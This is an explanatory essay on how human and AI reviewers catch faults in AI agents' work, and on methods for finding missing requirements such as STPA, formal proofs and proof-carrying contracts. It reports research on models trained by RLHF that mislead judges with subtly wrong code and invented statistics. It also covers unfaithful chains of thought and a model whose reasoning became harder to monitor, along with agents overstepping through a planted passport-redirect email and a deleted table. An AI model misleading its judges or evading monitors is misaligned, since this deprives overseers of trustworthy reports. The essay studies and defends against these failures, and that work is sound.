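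AI reviewers can also help by reading what people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI had examined the code behind a paper. One thought a human reviewer would never have opened the code, where the AI had found a problem that would make the paper's core data wrong. However, some experts checked the AI's claims with another AI tool, and one admitted not reading all the code. Their comments are therefore good evidence that AI reviewers examine more of the material, but weaker evidence that their findings are correct.

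### People reading with an AI critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors recorded each bug and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the programs, some with the critic's comments and some without.

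The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they sometimes lacked background knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and finally because some bugs were very hard to spot.

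The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated similar answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. It still shows that people had approved some bad answers and changed their minds once a critic pointed out the problem.

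The critic also invented bugs. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They did this mostly by choosing which of its comments to keep, and they added their own less often.

That can be a problem if the list is incomplete. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers given an automated review found no more of the planted issues than developers who reviewed the code by hand. They found barely any beyond those in the automated review, which had missed some serious ones. The AI models were much weaker than today's, but a better list might make people even less inclined to look further. If an AI reviewer didn't mention who else reads the price table, a developer who started from its list would be less likely to ask. Developers could write down their own concerns before they see the AI's, so that its list adds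 to theirs instead of replacing it.

The critic experiment used short pieces of code, each in a single file. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program, which are often the ones reviewers most need help with.

### Wrong work that convinces people

An AI system's wrong answers can become more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly or that an automatic scorer predicts they would. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

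In the programming experiment, ten computer science and engineering students judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, people had written only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore imitated a hurried human judge during training by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem.

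Training hardly changed how many programs were correct, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If 20% of programs are correct and the students approve all of those, then by the earlier formula for the value of a pass, the share of approved programs that are correct falls from 46% to 34%.

The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of a student's tests, which the model had never seen, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students could not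 follow the code and relied on their tests.

A second experiment tested misleading explanations. The model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After the model's training, they accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. When the training reward was instead based on the general preferences of chatbot users, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the person judging its answer cited them as a reason to agree.

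Both models were small by current standards, and people with more time would probably have caught more of the errors. But the researchers also trained a model that was rewarded for being correct rather than seeming correct. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding the model with a score that shared the weaknesses of human judges.

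### Chains of thought

A chain of thought gives a reader something to check besides the finished work. The reader may be a person, but developers more often use another language model, called a monitor, because a heavily used agent writes more than anyone could read.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties that make it possible to monitor a model's reasoning. These are legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model scored chains of thought on both, and several leading models did well on difficult benchmarks. But coverage, like Jia and colleagues' three properties, concerns only the output, so it doesn't measure whether the text reveals by-products.

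*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on ordinary questions, without planted hints. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. Something other than the arguments, such as a preference for saying yes, probably decided at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely.

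A model that seems faithful may still be hard to monitor. *Lie to Me* cites research that treats faithfulness and ease of monitoring as separate properties, because a model can leave out a key factor without writing anything false. Some model families were much easier to monitor than others.

Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's system card, the longer safety report that accompanied the release, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour (quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*). The tests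 put the model in various scenarios to find out what information a monitor needs to catch it misbehaving.

The decrease appeared even when nobody gave the model a reason to hide anything. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra may well have misbehaved less, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote down less incriminating information would also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence from the actions themselves, such as a record of what the agent changed. OpenAI concludes that developers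 need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) leaves open the question of how much monitorability is enough. It also warns that future models might do some of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave less to read.

A high score on OpenAI's measure would still not have helped the billing team, because the measure covers only misbehaviour that somebody has defined in advance and that the model might reveal. The agent that replaced the price table wrote out its whole plan and did nothing it had reason to hide, so a monitor looking for misconduct would have found none.

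### Requirements that nobody gave the reader

The previous experiments mostly used faults that a reader could recognise from the code, the specification or general knowledge. Other faults can be recognised only by readers who know what the work is for. In an essay published by O'Reilly, a programmer describes asking an AI agent for an app that would show when to leave home for the bus. The app predicted the arrival time perfectly, but for a bus going in the opposite direction, because the agent had chosen the wrong stop. A reviewer could not have found this mistake in the code without knowing where the programmer wanted to go.

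Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, ran three small experiments on this kind of fault. Each used five short functions with one planted bug apiece, and the AI reviewers received no specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a list that stops one item early. Claude found all of them in all five attempts.

In the second experiment, the code was wrong only because it broke a professional convention. Claude always found three of these bugs, but in each case the code contained a clue, such as a fixed number of 365 days. It found a fourth, about shares in a start-up, in four of five attempts. It never found the last, in a function that used a straight line to estimate an interest rate between two known dates. Bond traders conventionally use a logarithmic scale for this. In every attempt, Claude questioned whether the data was sorted instead,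 and declared the function correct.

Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. In the first version, comments in the code happened to state the conventions, so Claude only had to compare the comments with the code.

The third experiment used four AI reviewers and less familiar conventions. The table shows how often each reviewer found the bug in five attempts.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
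|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the trading day for natural gas begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How to calculate the check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to bill for electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the two reserves, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. In all five attempts, Claude missed the error and confidently stated that the swapped figures were the official rule.

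In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug, the reviewer found the bug either every time or never, so running the same reviewer again would have found almost nothing new. If two reviewers each miss 40% of bugs, together they would miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same bugs. Using models from different companies helps with some bugs, such as the fuel reserves bug that Gemini found, but it did not help with the medical codes. Zietsman argues that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

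The experiments are very small, and Zietsman calls the results directional rather than statistically significant. Tests written for each bug caught all of them, but whoever wrote the tests already knew where the bug was, so this doesn't show that ordinary tests would do as well. Two of the four reviewers also came from the same model family.

All of these conventions are published somewhere. Zietsman points out that a public experiment cannot test the hardest case, a rule found only in a company's private documents. The billing team's use of the price table is that kind of fact, so no AI reviewer could remember it from its training data.

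### Harms on nobody's list

Most of these experiments measured how well readers find planted bugs, wrong answers or deliberate misbehaviour. Of the four kinds of harm, these mainly cover harmful means and errors in the result itself. Known by-products, such as the guard's death, and derivable consequences, such as the lockout, can occur even when the result is right and the agent has done nothing it would want to hide.

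Using real bugs only partly solves this problem. The bugs in the two October experiments came from real projects, so some may have been side effects that nobody had specified. But the researchers could count only bugs that somebody had already found. If an agent had warned about the lockout before it happened, *PROBE* would have scored the warning as a false report until a maintainer fixed the permissions.

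None of the experiments described here asked readers to predict a plan's side effects and then checked the predictions against what happened. Zietsman's came closest, because the reviewers had to supply a requirement that nobody had given them, but the bugs still made the function's own result wrong. A direct test could give readers the plans behind past incidents without the outcomes and count how many readers ask about what went wrong. It would also have to count their other objections, since a reader who objects to everything will always raise the right one. For AI readers, the incidents would have to be unpublished, or a model might reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it.

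## Ways to find missing requirements

A reader finds a missing requirement only if they think to ask the right question. Several methods are designed to prompt such questions. People use some before writing the program, some while checking it, and some only after release.

### Settling what a request means

Lahiri proposes starting with the request itself. In intent formalisation, a language model turns the request into checkable properties, and the user settles the cases in which different readings give different results. Take the request to remove duplicates from a list. For a user who wants to drop every number that has a duplicate, Lahiri gives two conditions:

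- every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input;
- every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, these conditions accept 1, 3, 4 and reject 1, 2, 3, 4.

Most users would rather judge an example than read conditions like these. A tool called TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It shows the user one such input with a proposed result and asks whether the result is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answer. The input 1, 2, 3 would not help, because every candidate returns it unchanged. The input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 separates programs that keep one copy of the 2 from programs that keep none. If the user wants one copy, the input 3, 1, 2, 1 can then separate programs that keep the original order from programs that sort.

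In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported less mental effort with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the difference is large. Lahiri also describes an experiment in which language models wrote postconditions from descriptions of Java programs. The postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection, including some that an older tool had missed.

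Engineers can also test a specification before any program exists. They take an input with a known right answer, alter the answer in several ways, and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. Lahiri's two conditions reject [1, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 4], but they accept [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. They also accept [4, 3, 1], which is wrong only if the user wants the order preserved.

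TiCoder can't generate a useful question when all its candidate programs make the same choice. For example, in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for a program to copy a file from one location to another in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. The request could mean copying the file within the remote computer, sending it there from the controlling computer, or fetching it back. The researchers meant copying within the remote computer, but all six models wrote only programs that sent the file from the controlling computer.

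### Constraints left out of the prompt

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured how often AI-written code breaks constraints that the prompt leaves out. They took 49 short programming problems, removed constraints from each description, and turned those constraints into hidden tests. One shortened prompt asked for the unique elements of a list but no longer mentioned that they should be in ascending order. The models also saw one test that a program could pass without meeting the hidden constraints. For each problem, the researchers calculated

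violation rate = (programs that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one) / (programs that pass the visible test)

Each model wrote five programs per problem. More than 92% of the programs passed the visible test, but the average violation rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. With so few problems, the difference between the models could be due to chance.

The rates are high partly because nobody could have guessed some of the constraints. One required the program to sort a list in descending order if its first and last numbers had an even sum. Another required it to reverse any string that contained no letters. But no program broke a hidden constraint that the usual way of writing it already met, such as listing prime factors in ascending order, which the standard method does anyway. The study therefore shows that models fill gaps with the usual choice. The researchers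 didn't give the same prompts to people, so we can't tell from the study whether models guess worse than people do.

For 45 of the 47 problems that Sonnet could be scored on, either all of its passing programs broke a hidden constraint or none did. It may therefore reveal little to generate more programs and compare them, as with the file that six models copied in the same direction.

Asking the user directly would have settled any of these cases. Haing and colleagues cite one study in which clarifying questions raised test pass rates and another in which ambiguous prompts cut pass rates by about 80%. They also say that models rarely ask for clarification by default. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on AI-written software, recommends developing models that ask users about their unstated assumptions.

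However, the user has to know the answer. If the agent that replaced the price table had asked the shop's developers who else read it, they might have sincerely said nobody did. Questions also take attention, and users who approve every command without reading it may treat a long list of questions the same way.

Councilman and colleagues suggest showing users what a program would do beyond their request. In their system, Astrogator, the user first confirms a formal version of the request that reads almost like English. The system then checks the program against it and can list the program's extra actions and assumptions. For example, a program that downloads a code repository may first install the software the download needs. In another task, a model asked to lock a user's password edited the system's password file directly and also changed the settings for when the password had to be reset.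 A list of extra actions would let the user object to such a change, even if they had not forbidden it in advance.

On 21 Ansible tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. But the researchers left the list of extra actions out of this evaluation, so the results don't show whether users would notice a harmful action on the list. The list covers only the kinds of change that Astrogator's model of a computer represents.

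### Starting from what people could lose

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from possible losses instead of the functions a program should perform. Nancy Leveson developed it for systems in which an accident can happen even though no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an example from Washington state involving a car rental company's anti-theft device. The device worked exactly as its designers intended, disabling a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement caused the device to disable the cars. The ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

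In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to a small calendar agent. The agent's job is to resolve clashes, and it can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user adds a medical appointment at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting to three o'clock, but its email to colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. The agent would still pass a test that checks only whether the clash is gone and Bob has heard about the new time.

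STPA has four steps, which work as follows for this agent:

1. Identify losses and hazards. Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, then invert each value to get a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value prompt notice, so another is hearing about a change too late. A hazard is a state that can lead to a loss, such as an email draft that contains medical details.
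2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback they receive. The user instructs the agent, and the agent changes the calendar and sends emails. It knows about the calendar only what the list of events contains.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), analysts consider what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, or too long or short.
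4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might reveal the appointment because it reads the details of every event together and nothing marks which of them Bob may see.

The table applies the third step to the command that sends an email about the moved meeting.

| What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The agent sends no email | Bob arrives at noon |
| The email contains the wrong details | Colleagues learn about the medical appointment |
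| The agent sends the email before changing the calendar, and the change then fails | Bob arrives at three for a meeting at noon |
| The agent stops after emailing some of the attendees | The others arrive at noon |

Doshi and colleagues turn the losses into two requirements. Emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and attendees must hear promptly about every change. They then write specifications that software outside the agent could enforce. An email must leave out the details of any event that its recipient isn't attending, and the agent must email every attendee after each change.

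They checked these rules in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules, but once they were added it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The check covered only a model of an agent. A working agent would need reliable labels for private information, and a wrong label could still let the appointment leak.

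STPA could also have helped with the price table. An analyst who listed late invoices as a possible loss would have asked what the billing team needs to prepare invoices. The analyst would still have had to think of invoices, but asking a company's departments what they could lose is easier than asking them to review a database plan. However, anyone left off the list in the first step is likely to be missing from the rest of the analysis.

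Leveson and Thomas write that in comparisons, analysts using STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many others. In some comparisons, the analysts studied a system that had had an accident they didn't know about, and only those using STPA found the cause. The handbook's introduction gives no figures for these comparisons, and Leveson has an interest in the method's success. Nobody seems to have run a similar blind test on readers of AI reasoning.

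The sources also disagree about how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less time and money than traditional methods, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

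Language models can draft much of this analysis, but they introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a 2026 paper, applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool. One hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a safety report while validation errors are unresolved. A model also can't list the billing team as affected without information that the team uses the table.

### Checks that don't share the program's mistakes

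A check can reveal a missing requirement or a false assumption only if it doesn't depend on the same assumption as the program. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a case from a restaurant's payment system that Dubray built with Claude models.

When the cash register sends the payment company Finix a request to charge a card, it includes a key. If the connection fails, the register can repeat the request with the same key, and Finix won't charge the card twice. Finix instead returns an error and the ID of the existing charge. The register needs this ID to check whether the customer has already paid.

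The project included an emulator, a program that imitates Finix so that developers can test the register without real payments. The emulator put the ID in a particular field of the error message, and the register's code looked for it there. Dubray ran the code against the emulator and used a model checker, which explores every state a formal model of the system can reach.

These checks found seven gaps in how the system handled failures. In one, an employee cancels a sale while the register is still setting up the charge, but the customer can still tap a card and pay for a sale that the register shows as cancelled. In another, the register accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.

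But the checks could not show that the code looked for the ID in a field Finix doesn't use. Dubray discovered this by sending a repeated request to Finix's own test server, which put the ID in a link and in the text of the message. The register's procedure for recovering from a repeated request could therefore never run. A different safeguard would have kept the sale on record for later verification, so the main effect was a delay.

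More tests would not have helped if they had all used the emulator. Suppose that a share *c* of a program's faults come from beliefs that the programmer and the tester share, and that the tester's tests never catch these. Suppose also that each test misses any other fault with probability *m*, independently of the other tests. After *n* tests, the share of faults that remain is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

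If *c* is 10% and *m* is 50%, one test leaves 55% of the faults and ten tests leave about 10.1%. More tests cannot bring the share below 10%.

The value of *c* may be high when one AI agent writes both the program and its tests. Burns and colleagues warn that agents can write large test suites that look thorough but confirm wrong behaviour, and that reliance on one dominant model creates shared blind spots. They suggest using different models to write tests and look for weaknesses. This helps only where the models' beliefs differ. A check against something outside the project can be more independent, as when OpenSSH exposed the wrong keys in Philipp's verified program. *HoldSpec* (2026), a formal model of how card payments are held and released, treats its agreement with a real payment service as something to test by experiment.

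Even an independent check won't find a requirement that exists only in somebody's head. An early version of Dubray's repair refunded customers automatically. The register can't limit which employees issue refunds, so this version would have let all of them do it. The formal checks found nothing wrong because the model contained no rule about who may refund money. Dubray, who also owns the restaurant, supplied that rule, and refunds stayed manual.

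### Finding harm after release

Some harms become visible only when people use the work. In a staged deployment, developers first release a change to a few users, watch what happens, and expand the release if nothing goes wrong. Nobody has to predict the harm, but the trial has to be large enough for it to occur. If a harm occurs independently with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is

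1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial of 30,000 uses has a 95% chance, but causes about three cases of harm on average. If the developers then stop, they avoid the roughly 100 cases expected in a million uses.

Somebody also has to notice the harm and connect it to the change. Automatic monitoring tracks only signals that developers chose, such as error rates and response times, so it can miss the same problems as a test suite. Users also complain about problems that nobody chose to measure. But people who don't use the system may not know whom to complain to, or even what harmed them.

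The timing of a trial matters too. A one-week trial of the new price table would have looked successful, because the billing team didn't need the prices until three weeks after the change. A trial that included one monthly billing cycle would have revealed the lockout.

A missing requirement discovered late does less harm if the action can be reversed. The agent could have renamed the old price table and kept it for two months instead of deleting it. The billing team would still have lost access, but the old table would have preserved the list of who could read it, so the developers could have restored the permissions in minutes. YoloFS gives users a similar chance to recover by holding back an agent's changes to their files. However, old versions take up space, and an old copy of customer records is one more thing for an attacker to steal.

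Other actions cannot be fully undone. The calendar agent can send a second email asking colleagues to ignore the first, but they will still know about the appointment. A short delay before sending each email would help only if the user noticed the mistake in time. Checking such actions beforehand is more useful than monitoring them afterwards.

Staged release also fails when harm appears only after exposure has grown and people can no longer repair the damage. Suppose manufacturers had first sold CFC refrigerators in one city and monitored the results for ten years. They would have found fewer poisonings and fires, and nothing to suggest a danger to the ozone layer. By the time Molina and Rowland published their warning, the gases had spread through the atmosphere, and stopping production could not remove them.

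### How much can people specify?

Because many harms are hard to undo, some researchers want to prove as much as possible before an AI system acts. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues for this for software. Proofs used to take too much work for most programs. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to greatly reduce this work, and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. In Kleppmann's view, invented steps in a proof do no harm because the checker rejects them and the AI system has to try again.

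Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a broader argument in 2023. They want people to control very capable AI systems by requiring proof that the systems meet human specifications, since greater intelligence can't make a false theorem true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components of such an approach:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
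- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally as a proof.

In W, S ⊢ R, the world model supplies W and the safety specification supplies R, so the proof would cover how the machine's behavior affects the world. For the lift door, a world model that included people's heights would show that a toddler can stand below the beam.

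Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that strong guarantees of this kind are unrealistic for the physical world. He argued that a proof applies to a model, and that for the most serious dangers nobody can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. One possible reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors stay within known limits. An engineer can assume a heavier lift door and a slower motor than the real ones and still prove that the door stops in time. This works when people know which quantities matter. In 1930, people didn't know that a refrigerant could damage the ozone layer, and no safety margin on its toxicity or flammability would have prevented that damage.

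Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to the specification, where people must decide whether the proved properties are the ones they care about. AI systems could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing details in translation manageable. Aletheia gives some reason to doubt this, since it gave many correct answers to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. An AI system might also replace a complicated program with a simpler one that is easier to prove correct, and so leave out the part that contained the bug.

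Kleppmann is right that a proof covers inputs no reviewer would think of, but a reviewer can notice that the proved property is the wrong one or that the program also does something else.

### Proving a few critical conditions

A middle position is to prove a few conditions whose violation would be serious and use other methods for everything else. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The agent has no other way to reach what the contract protects.

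In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three conditions that must hold at all times:

- the agent commits at most €2,000, including fees;
- the passport goes only to the designated consulate;
- every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then receives a 5, so the agent still can't book it. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this because the address isn't on the approved list. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the agency's motive or recognising the email as an attack.

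This approach avoids the need to list every dangerous action. The family sets a total budget, and the agent can divide the money in any way as long as it proves that each payment stays within the total. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, but it depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a booking service charged a fee that its description left out, the family could pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was valid. Dubray's experience with Finix shows how easily such a description can be wrong.

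Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing the contract takes substantial work and that enforcing it can't correct mistakes in it. They suggest reusing reviewed templates for common tasks such as payments and bookings. A template can also include requirements that people discovered through earlier mistakes, so that each new customer doesn't have to rediscover them.

Their travel contract shows why the other methods are still necessary. The agent reaches its goal when it has a confirmed hotel for each of the three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. The formula doesn't require the hotels to be in the same country, so an agent could book one in Lisbon, one in Oslo and one in Athens, stay within the budget, and prove that it had finished. Anyone in the family would see the problem immediately, but under the contract the Airlock then pays the agency its €300 without asking them.
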